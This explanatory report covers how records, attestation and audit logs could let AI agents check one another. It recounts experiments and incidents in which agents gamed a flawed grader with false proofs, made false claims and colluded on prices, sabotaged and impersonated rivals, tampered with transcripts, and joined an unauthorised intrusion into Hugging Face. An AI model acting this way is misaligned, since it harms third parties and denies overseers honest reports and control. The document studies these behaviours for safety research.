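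Matching hashes show that A is running a particular file, but B also needs to know what the file does. If the source code is public, B can read it, build the program, and check that the result matches A's file. This works only if building the same source always produces an identical file. B can also rely on others to check, since one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted file. The source code for the chip's lowest layers of software isn't public, so B has to trust the manufacturer for those.

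The approved software must also prevent later changes. If it lets an administrator log in, the administrator could alter the program after B has checked it. Anyone who extracts the chip's secret numbers can also sign false reports.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google and several outside organisations announced that they had used an enclave to test one of Google's AI models. Outside testers usually send their questions to the model's owner, which could then train future models on them. Companies rarely give testers the model's weights instead. The enclave let the organisations run the test without revealing the questions to Google or the weights to the testers.

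AVERI, an American non-profit that audits AI companies, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material.

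The weights and the questions went into an enclave on Google's cloud, and the code could run only after both sides had approved it. Each side could black out parts of its code. Under the intended design, blacked-out parts could call only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. AVERI could then approve code it couldn't fully read, because the code wouldn't be able to leak AVERI's questions. According to MINT Research, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

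The pilot showed that two organisations could run a confidential test on a confidential model under this arrangement. Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

They also acknowledge several gaps. Google's software contained proprietary functions that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because these require private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

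Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical report supports this only for someone who trusts Google's uninspected code, Google's attestation service, and the chipmakers Intel and Nvidia. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude against the user. Their argument is less reassuring when the cloud provider also owns the model being tested. AVERI had to trust Google for part of the evidence, so the pilot supports attestation between rivals less strongly than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

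The procedure also did not check whether the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to the public, so AVERI had to take Google's word for it. To rely on such a test, an agent would need proof that the agent it was dealing with ran the tested weights with the same instructions and tools.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money or other assets and releases them according to fixed rules. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) connects program equilibrium with the blockchain Ethereum, where smart contracts can read each other's code. Many computers run the same contract and compare the results, so users don't have to trust a single machine. Unlike neural networks, most smart contracts are short enough for people to analyse.

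A contract can hold deposits in escrow until both sides have done what they promised. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each player deposits 0.6 and loses it by cheating. Cheating a cooperator now earns 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, less than the 1 from cooperating. Against a player who cheats, cheating loses 0.6 and cooperating loses 0.5. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

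The contract has to determine who cheated. If A promised a payment on the same blockchain, the contract can check whether it arrived. If A promised not to delete B's files, someone has to report the deletion, and the contract is only as reliable as that report. On a public blockchain, the deposits and payouts also leave a record that anyone can read. This kind of escrow therefore combines a commitment with a shared record of whether the parties kept it.

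### A record of programs instead of acts

One reading of these results is that commitment replaces records. In the theorems, two programs with no history can cooperate in a single encounter, and a log of past behavior would add nothing. Another reading is that commitment moves the need for records from conduct to code and hardware. B has to know which public keys belong to genuine chips, which chips are no longer secure, which hash belongs to which program, and what reviewers found when they examined that program.

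A list of approved programs could be much smaller than a log of conduct. If 1,000 agents run the same program and each acts a million times, the log needs a billion entries, whereas the list needs one. But whoever keeps the list could approve a dangerous program or show different lists to different agents. Public logs would make it easier to detect that agents had been shown different lists.

The list would also omit undeclared agents, much as the inspectors' accounts omitted Iraq's undeclared plants. In a program game, a player can act only through the program it submits, but a real operator could run a well-behaved agent in an enclave and a hostile one on another machine. Attestation can't rule this out.

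The first reading fits short programs that control all the relevant actions, such as a contract that holds both sides' deposits. The second is more convincing for agents built on large neural networks, though even it may be too optimistic. As long as nobody can reliably predict a network's behavior from its weights, the best evidence about an agent will often be how the same model behaved in tests and earlier work. Attestation would help others connect that history to the agent they are dealing with, but someone would still have to record the history.

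## AI agents that reported or ignored each other's cheating

A record of an AI agent's behavior helps other agents only if they read it and can act on it. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers gave groups of AI agents shared information about each other and observed what the agents did with it.

Google DeepMind describes one of these experiments in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 mathematics problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. An automated grader accepted or rejected each proof, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library that the agents could read. The agents could also post on a public board and send each other private messages. Their instructions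 forbade cheating and warned that a submission that bypassed the checks would earn nothing.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that each problem closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted proof, so only the first agent got credit.

The library was a shared record of accepted work that the agents largely did not control, because the platform wrote the entries and no agent could remove them. But an entry meant only that the grader had accepted a proof, and the grader had a flaw.

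### A library that spread the cheat and exposed it

The run started at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, or one every 92 seconds on average. Then an agent called prover-theta found a way to get false proofs past the grader. Over the next 27 minutes the agents got the grader to accept proofs for the other 34 problems, one every 48 seconds, although these problems were presumably harder.

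Agents that searched the library for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out how they had passed, and copied the method into their own notes. Later they also shared it in messages. But the library also exposed the cheating, because an agent that read the proofs closely could see that they proved nothing. An agent called prover-beta audited the library and privately warned three others that "there is no math!"

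According to The Next Web, DeepMind's researchers argue that cutting off communication would have removed this audit without preventing the cheating. Their claim about the audit is stronger than their claim about prevention. Prover-theta found the flaw alone, so some cheating would have happened anyway, but the method would probably have spread more slowly without the library.

DeepMind sorted the agents into four groups:

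- Exploiters (9%) dismissed the rules and used the flaw.
- Converts (5%) hesitated or refused at first, then cheated as well.
- Whistleblowers (24%) refused to cheat and objected.
- Unaware agents (62%) never noticed, and kept working on honest proofs until no problems were left.

Every agent could have read the false proofs, but the problems ran out in under half an hour, before most of the agents had noticed anything.

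The converts saw in the library that their peers had submitted false proofs without penalty, which was evidence that cheating was safe. One concluded that the warning against cheating "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up on honest work after rivals repeatedly closed problems they were still trying to solve. Unlike in the theory of contagion, the spread of cheating did little harm to the agent that started it, because the cheats kept their credit and the honest agents ran out of problems.

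### Whistleblowers without sanctions

Prover-beta filed reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheaters, and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw worked, chose not to use it, warned everyone on the public board and quit. Prover-phi suspected that the exercise was a test of the agents' alignment, and demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes.

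None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback address that nobody read until the run ended. Clark notes that they also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. Prover-beta's boycott didn't hurt the cheats either. Unlike a medieval merchant, who needed others to trade with, they could collect credit alone, and the boycott left them with one fewer rival.

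The grader gave DeepMind's agents a shared verdict, which the two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model lacked. But the verdict was wrong, and the agents could not appeal it.

DeepMind's researchers recommend graduated sanctions and procedures for settling disputes, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources. The agents had no such procedures in this experiment, so it can't show whether they would have worked. Their effect would depend heavily on their design. Suppose any ten agents could freeze a library entry until someone rechecked it. The 24 whistleblowers could have frozen every false proof, but the 14 cheats could have frozen honest ones in return. A threshold of 15 would have left the cheats without enough votes, while the whistleblowers could still have frozen each false proof if at least 15 of them noticed it within minutes. A better proof checker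 could have settled these disputes, but few other kinds of conduct can be checked so conclusively.

The same pattern appeared in other runs, according to The Next Web, so the outbreak was not a one-off. But the percentages and timings come from a single run of a model that Google has since replaced, so they don't show that 24% is the usual share of whistleblowers. MINT Research reports that three to six agents on the July 2026 message board considered telling a human, and none did. DeepMind's agents had an explicit rule against cheating, an address for complaints, and a reason of their own to object, because the cheating agents were taking problems the others could have solved.

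### Whether other agents believe a witness

Even with a way to impose sanctions, whistleblowers would have to convince the agents that hadn't noticed the cheating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests of how well AI agents weigh what others tell them.

In one experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two possible investments, and then voted. The facts they all shared favored the worse option. Individual agents also held facts that should have changed the decision, but they had to share these and persuade the rest. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, while the other models' groups did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. A lone agent that had discovered cheating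 might similarly fail to persuade its peers.

In the other test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, much as in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's model. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% however often the scout lied, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

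The groups gave too little weight to a truthful minority, while the Sonnet models gave too much to a liar. Making agents more sceptical in general would reduce the second error but increase the first. Anthropic points out that people rely on reputations and courts to judge which sources deserve trust, and that agents don't yet have anything equivalent. A record of which agents had given accurate reports in the past could complement better judgement by helping agents tell an honest witness from a liar.

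### Businesses with separate ledgers

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had much less information in common than those in DeepMind's experiment, which could all read the same library. The agents competed in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. Usually four agents run vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 and is scored on its own profit. The agents can see each other's prices and stock. They can also send each other money, goods and emails, but only the named recipient sees an email.

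Each agent had a banking tool that showed a current balance and recent transactions, apparently for its own account only. Li and colleagues describe no ledger that all the agents could read. If agent A claimed to have paid agent B, B could presumably check its own account for the money, but agent C could not check B's account. The simulator kept a full log of events, which the researchers later used to determine who had told the truth.

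The study covers 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. An AI model sorted the emails, and a conventional program compared their factual claims with the simulator's log. The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a false factual claim, or a proposal to fix retail prices or divide up customers. By this standard, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. Such emails appeared in every run, and false claims made up about 65% of them.

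When two other AI models sorted the emails, the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%, so the result doesn't depend much on which model judged them. All three models may have missed many misaligned emails. The first model caught only 57% of the misaligned emails in a set of 50 that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the error.

The agents usually made claims without first checking their own records. Of the 755 emails with at least one claim that the sender's tools could settle, only 20.5% came directly after the sender checked such a claim. This figure measures how careful senders were, not how often recipients checked what others told them, so the study provides little evidence about how well these agents audited each other.

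Consulting the records did not ensure accuracy either. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, such as saying they had sent money when they had not, and they could have checked every one against the banking ledger. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. Agents could rarely use the inventory tools to check their claims about deliveries of goods, because the tools listed current stock but not past transfers. An agent could have confirmed its deliveries without the tools if it had kept notes of them.

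It is unclear how many of the false claims were deliberate. The researchers had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 emails in this category. The main judge found a stated intention to deceive in none of them, and the other two judges found one in only a handful. But summaries can leave out intentions, and the main judge also found 69 emails that looked innocent although the reasoning behind them showed knowing misrepresentation. The distinction may not matter much at first to the agent receiving a false claim, because it needs to know whether the money arrived. It matters more when the group decides on a sanction, because a penalty that would deter a liar may do nothing to correct an agent that misreads its own ledger.

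Agents responded to how others had treated them, though often not in a way that would discourage misconduct. If at least one of the last five emails from a partner had been misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high, so an agent that would otherwise send one 12% of the time would do so about 18% of the time. Some of these replies may have been retaliation, which can deter cheating, but accepting a partner's offer to fix prices also counted as misaligned. The data are observational, so they can't establish that the earlier email caused the reply.

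Misaligned emails also became less common as the year went on, with the odds falling by about a tenth every 30 days. Theories of repeated games with a known end suggest the opposite, because the threat of future punishment weakens as the end approaches. One possible reason for the decline is that agents tested each other early on and then settled into routines. Another is that the worst-behaved businesses went bankrupt, but this can't explain the whole decline, because individual agents also behaved better over time.

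### Visible prices and collusion

About 21% of the misaligned emails in the vending study, or roughly 70, concerned collusion. In one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a competitor running Gemini 3 Pro to propose charging $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3 for water. In at most about 1% of all the emails, an agent rejected such a proposal as anti-competitive.

Whistleblowers were far more common in DeepMind's swarm than among the vending agents, perhaps because the swarm's agents had a rule against cheating and lost credit to agents that broke it. The vending agents' instructions neither allowed nor forbade collusion, which would have harmed customers outside the group. Agents may be more willing to report misconduct that hurts them than misconduct they could profit from, though the experiments differ in too many ways to test this.

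Anthropic tested collusion more directly by placing three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In this type of game, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so rivals that act independently should push the price down to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public price board.

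A public list of prices can be enough to deter sellers from undercutting each other. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 for an item, charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, so that each earns 125 a round. A seller that charges 14.99 takes all the customers and earns 499 once. The others see the lower price and cut theirs to cost, and nobody profits from then on. Undercutting therefore reduces a seller's total discounted profit if its discount factor is at least 0.75. With eight sellers, each has a smaller share to lose, and the threshold rises to about 0.875. The cartels that worried about secret price cuts had no public price list and had to build a record of sales instead.

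Anthropic's agents may not have reasoned this way. Anthropic stresses how alike its agents behave, and copies of one model may set the same price simply because they respond alike to the same situation. Anthropic also doesn't report how many times it ran the pricing game. In the vending study, however, models from different companies proposed price-fixing to each other, which makes it less likely that identical agents are the whole explanation.

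Newer models still make and break such deals. In a July 2026 round of the vending simulation, three competitors began to coordinate their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The models could report misconduct to management, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Every report received the same automated reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", so the agents had no reason to expect a result, as in DeepMind's experiment.

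The models in these studies go out of date within months, and their successors do not always behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but found that the later Claude Fable 5 behaved more like those earlier models again. In the vending study, a model's profit ranking when it ran a business alone did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails, and stronger models did not single out weaker ones.

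### Sabotage under another agent's name

It may be harder to tell who changed something on a shared computer than who posted a price on a public board. In another experiment, Anthropic told each of three copies of the same model to rewrite one program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents came to see each other as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. Some disguised malicious code as the work of another agent. A log of what ran on the machine would then have pointed to the wrong agent, unless it tied each action to an identity that the others couldn't imitate.

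Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. The agents had no dedicated record of conduct, so in many of the truces they left notes in the shared project files, in which they admitted what they had done, explained their conflicting instructions and asked for a human to decide.

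In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead settled the dispute with a contest over which version of the program performed best. This gave them a common standard, although the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor its own version. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

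## A message board that 1,200 AI agents built for themselves

When Anthropic's agents made their truces, they left notes in project files that researchers had given them. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, created their own shared record and used it to coordinate an attack on another company.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on its own task, but some of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these found it could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the agents used, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the message board had grown to about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’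 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of these agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Agents at OpenAI had built such boards before. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first post to 12 May, when an agent in training asked others for a missing file. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to a test whose agents were using a board, but advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package store, and OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the store. Two days later the agents were posting again. The board was on OpenAI's servers, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance.

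It may take very little for agents to start coordinating like this. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the situation with a group of agents, half of which could not finish their tasks. A single configuration line listing a shared board was enough for the agents to start coordinating on it.

The board spread mistakes as well as discoveries. Within hours, the agents had found an illegitimate way to produce the answer to any of their tasks. But they had read that the test's grader would also check how they got their answers, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mostly because they hoped to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

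### Holds, vetoes and precedents

The board had no moderator and no accounts. Any agent that found it could post anything under any name. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages, but Wijk and colleagues saw none succeed.

Within days, the agents developed rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file or a line of work. It could post HOLD to make others wait, GO to let them proceed, or VETO to object to a plan. About 3,800 of the roughly 63,000 messages were for this kind of coordination. One agent with a large budget assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that originated with it.

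In one case these rules worked much as their inventors might have hoped. A team had agreed that only agent B would write to a certain shared file, but the file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it used the board to find out what the group would accept. It found that another agent had once restored a file in an emergency after waiting for a while. D then announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded its copy. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

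The rules often failed, though. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent's complaint that others "ignored our pause requests". Agents protested and sometimes reversed the damage, but Wijk and colleagues describe no penalty for breaking the rules.

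### Nineteen keys in one morning

At about 07:00 GMT on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had posted under another agent's name by mistake and triggered an action. Another agent warned that impostors might do the same on purpose, since anyone could use any name. At 07:33 an agent called CDA23, one of that day's main coordinators, published a cryptographic key and announced that future GO messages would need a signature. By 09:51, 19 agents had published keys. They signed 429 messages by the end of the day, and CDA23 signed 90 of those.

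The signatures worked like those in public certificate logs, but no authority vouched for the keys. A valid signature proved only that a message came from whoever had published the key, who could be an impostor who had published one under another agent's name before that agent did. The signature also did not prove that the author of a GO had any right to give one.

Signatures also protect only readers who check them. Some agents did, but at least one asked itself whether it should verify a message, noted that it looked signed, and ran a script without checking. It then reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorisation, so anyone who relied on that report would have thought it had verified the signature.

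These agents wanted attribution so they could tell whose instructions to follow, and there is little sign that they used it to hold anyone responsible. But the technique spread easily to a later group of agents, who found the board after 13 July and began signing messages too.

### Restraint within the group

The agents sometimes stopped each other. One considered using an email account it had found on a hijacked machine to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this might be manipulative and asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had itself found the Hugging Face credentials that the group used in the attack and shared them on the board.

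A few agents refused to take part. One refused after reading on the board that others were taking control of Hugging Face's machines, which it called "clearly unethical". OpenAI also says that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Such refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As in DeepMind's swarm, a record of what others were doing could make misconduct look acceptable. Another agent stopped because nobody had authorised it to touch Hugging Face's systems. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

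The conventions that blocked the email also helped the attack, because they made agents defer to the group, and most of the group was taking part in the break-in. A shared record helps agents coordinate whatever their goal is, so the same habits might be useful with a different one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the incident as days of sustained, coordinated work, which prompted an experiment to see what similar agents would do with a problem worth solving.

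None of the three to six agents that considered telling a human did so. Some decided it wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, but did not look for one. A few instead reported the misconduct on the board, to the same group that was committing it. One of them had seen an exposed private key and called for urgent containment.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Three days later, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual account activity, and on 20 July the company linked that activity to the intrusion. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it improved that system after learning of the attack.

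### Matching messages to their authors

OpenAI asked for an outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and Cotra came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

They had a copy of the board, but the names on it did not reliably show who had written what. To find out, they needed transcripts, the logs of each agent's reasoning and actions that OpenAI's systems kept automatically. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and tried to trace them to transcripts in this set, but succeeded for only 25%.

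The investigators asked for a more complete set of transcripts, and OpenAI searched for every relevant one that mentioned the board's location, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators could now match 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and another six to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. If the true share had been exactly 95%, a sample of 100 would have had at least 99 matches only about 4% of the time. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimate that they saw slightly over 90% of what these agents did on the board.

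The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the first covered only messages about the attack. But the difference is large, and it came from how OpenAI selected the transcripts. Outsiders could not have identified most of the attackers from the first set alone. The larger set also confirmed that a name on the board usually belonged to a single agent.

### AI analysts and OpenAI's terms

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not read them in six days. The three delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, to cover less than a week of the agents' activity. OpenAI provided the credits for free.

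The AI analysts were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board, even though that approval came from the attackers themselves.

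About 5% of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysts investigating them. Wijk and colleagues caught no analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if one had. Using a model to investigate its own copies is an obvious weakness when AI agents check each other.

OpenAI also controlled much of what the investigators could study and publish. It set the dates they covered and agreed on seven questions with them. It could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledge that some editorial decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

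Readers disagreed about the report's value. In *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that nobody should call a report produced on these terms independent. Another considered it limited but much better than the company's account alone. METR wants outside investigators to have broad access in such cases, including running the models involved and analysing their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In this investigation, METR could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

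OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. The two statements may refer to different logs, but anyone who read only OpenAI's account would not know that the investigators' transcripts contained false entries.

### How far the agents could alter the evidence

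The false entries the investigators found were small tests, and they were easy to recognise partly because the agents discussed them in their recorded reasoning. Many agents also wanted to erase earlier parts of their transcripts, but the investigators found none that succeeded. The investigators may have missed more skilful tampering.

The board itself was more exposed to tampering, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it by 19 July, and OpenAI made the investigators' copy on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages significantly, since they had little reason to, but can't rule it out.

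The investigators could check the messages on the board only because OpenAI's systems had separately recorded what each agent thought and did. The agents did not choose what went into those transcripts, even if some managed to falsify a few entries. Without the transcripts, outsiders would have had about 63,000 messages signed with names that anyone could use, and no independent way to tell which of their claims were true.

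## Proposed logs for AI agents that work across organisations

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could trace messages to their authors because one company ran all the agents and kept their transcripts. When agents from different companies deal with each other, each company normally logs only its own side. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examine this problem for the Australian government in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

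Their report sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as in an insurer's internal claims system. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do on a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unknown parties on the internet, and no authority covers them all.

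Mutual checking would be most useful in open environments, but its tools are least developed there. Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer of identities for agents and no working reputation system that can cope with fake identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million accounts to only about 17,000 people.

The proposals are more concrete for federated governance. Reid and colleagues list three controls as "foundational", meaning that other safeguards depend on them:

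- A shared identity system links each agent to an organisation that answers for it. Other participants can check the link, but it doesn't tell them what the agent did or whether someone has stolen its key.
- A shared, trusted log lets each organisation verify that no other has altered the entries. It doesn't show that the entries were true or complete to begin with.
- Each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature doesn't prove that an action happened, but it commits the organisation to one account of it.

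Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

### One purchase in two companies' logs

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent negotiates with suppliers' agents on a marketplace to buy server hardware. The company authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

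Suppose the price is $14,000 and the marketplace runs a shared log. Each company stores the full text of its entries, while the shared log stores their hashes and arrival times, so neither company can rewrite or backdate an entry. The record could then look like this:

1. The buyer's company writes and signs a mandate for $20,000, which its agent shows to the seller.
2. The seller's agent writes and signs an offer of $14,000, and the buyer's agent signs a receipt. Both companies store the offer and the receipt.
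3. The buyer's system writes, signs and stores an entry that lowers the limit to $10,000. The seller never sees it.
4. The buyer's agent writes and signs an acceptance that refers to the offer, and the seller's agent signs a receipt. Again, both companies store both documents.

If the buyer refuses to pay, these entries show that its agent exceeded the limit and that the seller had seen only the old mandate. They don't determine which company should bear the loss. The marketplace needs rules for that, and Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree in advance on how to settle disputes and on what words such as "authorised" mean. They also suggest that both agents confirm the terms before committing, and that deals have a cooling-off period. Either measure might have given the manager a chance to stop this purchase.

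The dispute is harder to settle when an entry is missing. Suppose the buyer's agent cancels an hour after accepting, but the seller ships the servers anyway and has no cancellation in its log. If the seller's agent signed a receipt for the cancellation, the buyer can produce it to show that the seller's log is incomplete, as in PeerReview. Without a receipt, the shared log proves only that the buyer recorded the cancellation before the servers left. The message may have got lost, the seller may have ignored it, or the buyer may have logged it without sending it. The companies could avoid this uncertainty by agreeing that anything posted to the shared log counts as delivered.

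Receipts don't reveal conduct that the other company took no part in. If the seller's agent had fixed a minimum price with a rival's agent over a private channel, the buyer's records would not show it.

### Where three designs keep the record

*Audita*, by Du and Chen, proposes a log for factories and warehouses where AI models command machines from several manufacturers. After an accident, each company has a reason to blame the others. Every message carries its author's signature, cites the messages it responds to, and states its intended effect. A common recorder collects the messages and receipts and regularly publishes the root of a Merkle tree. The manufacturers, the factory's operator, its insurer and the regulator all hold the same root.

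*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes that the company operating an agent keep the log entries and put a 32-byte root for each batch of events on a public blockchain. Two companies can then check each other's entries without first agreeing on whose log to trust. But each company still has to hand over its entries. If it loses or withholds them, the blockchain proves only that some log existed.

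*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) lets each organisation certify its own agents and sign its own log. An organisation that controls the signing key could therefore rewrite its log and still pass every check. The checks also can't detect deletions from the end of the log, because nothing records how long it should be. Nguyen and Husain suggest independent witnesses as a remedy but did not build them.

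The organisation that the ATI log describes thus largely controls it. The Flight Recorder prevents a company from rewriting old entries unnoticed, but not from withholding them. Audita protects best against both, as long as the recorder receives the messages.

Audita is also the only one of the three designed to detect missing messages. It marks a message as missing if the record lacks it but another message cites it or someone holds a receipt for it. Agents that communicate outside the recorded channel leave no such citations or receipts. The Flight Recorder does not guarantee a complete record, since an action that bypasses the recording software leaves no entry. The paper suggests attested hardware that would make such a bypass harder, but does not implement it.

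Audita also uses the record to assign responsibility for harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two agents each issued a command that would have caused an accident on its own, both score one half. If messages are missing, Audita reports a range of possible scores. Deleting entries can widen this range, but can't raise the lower end for an agent whose own messages are all intact.

Even a complete record can make an innocent agent look responsible. A malicious agent could wait for a harmless message from another agent before issuing a harmful command, then cite that message as its reason. The harm would not have happened without the message, so the agent that sent it would count as a cause. Du and Chen therefore find an agent culpable only if it also violated a duty that the participants had registered in advance. This protects innocent agents, but the participants first have to agree on the duties.

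### What the logs reveal and what they cost

The Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. However, anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it. ATI logs store only a hash of what an agent asked a tool to do. A plain hash is weak protection for something easy to guess. If the only unknown in a logged request is a price, a rival can hash every whole-dollar amount up to $20,000 to find the match. Adding a secret random number to the request before hashing would prevent this.

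Both designs require little extra computation. In tests on mostly synthetic data, the Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that if the company posted a root every 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and about $6,900 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Posting less often is cheaper but gives an intruder more time to change recent entries before they are anchored.

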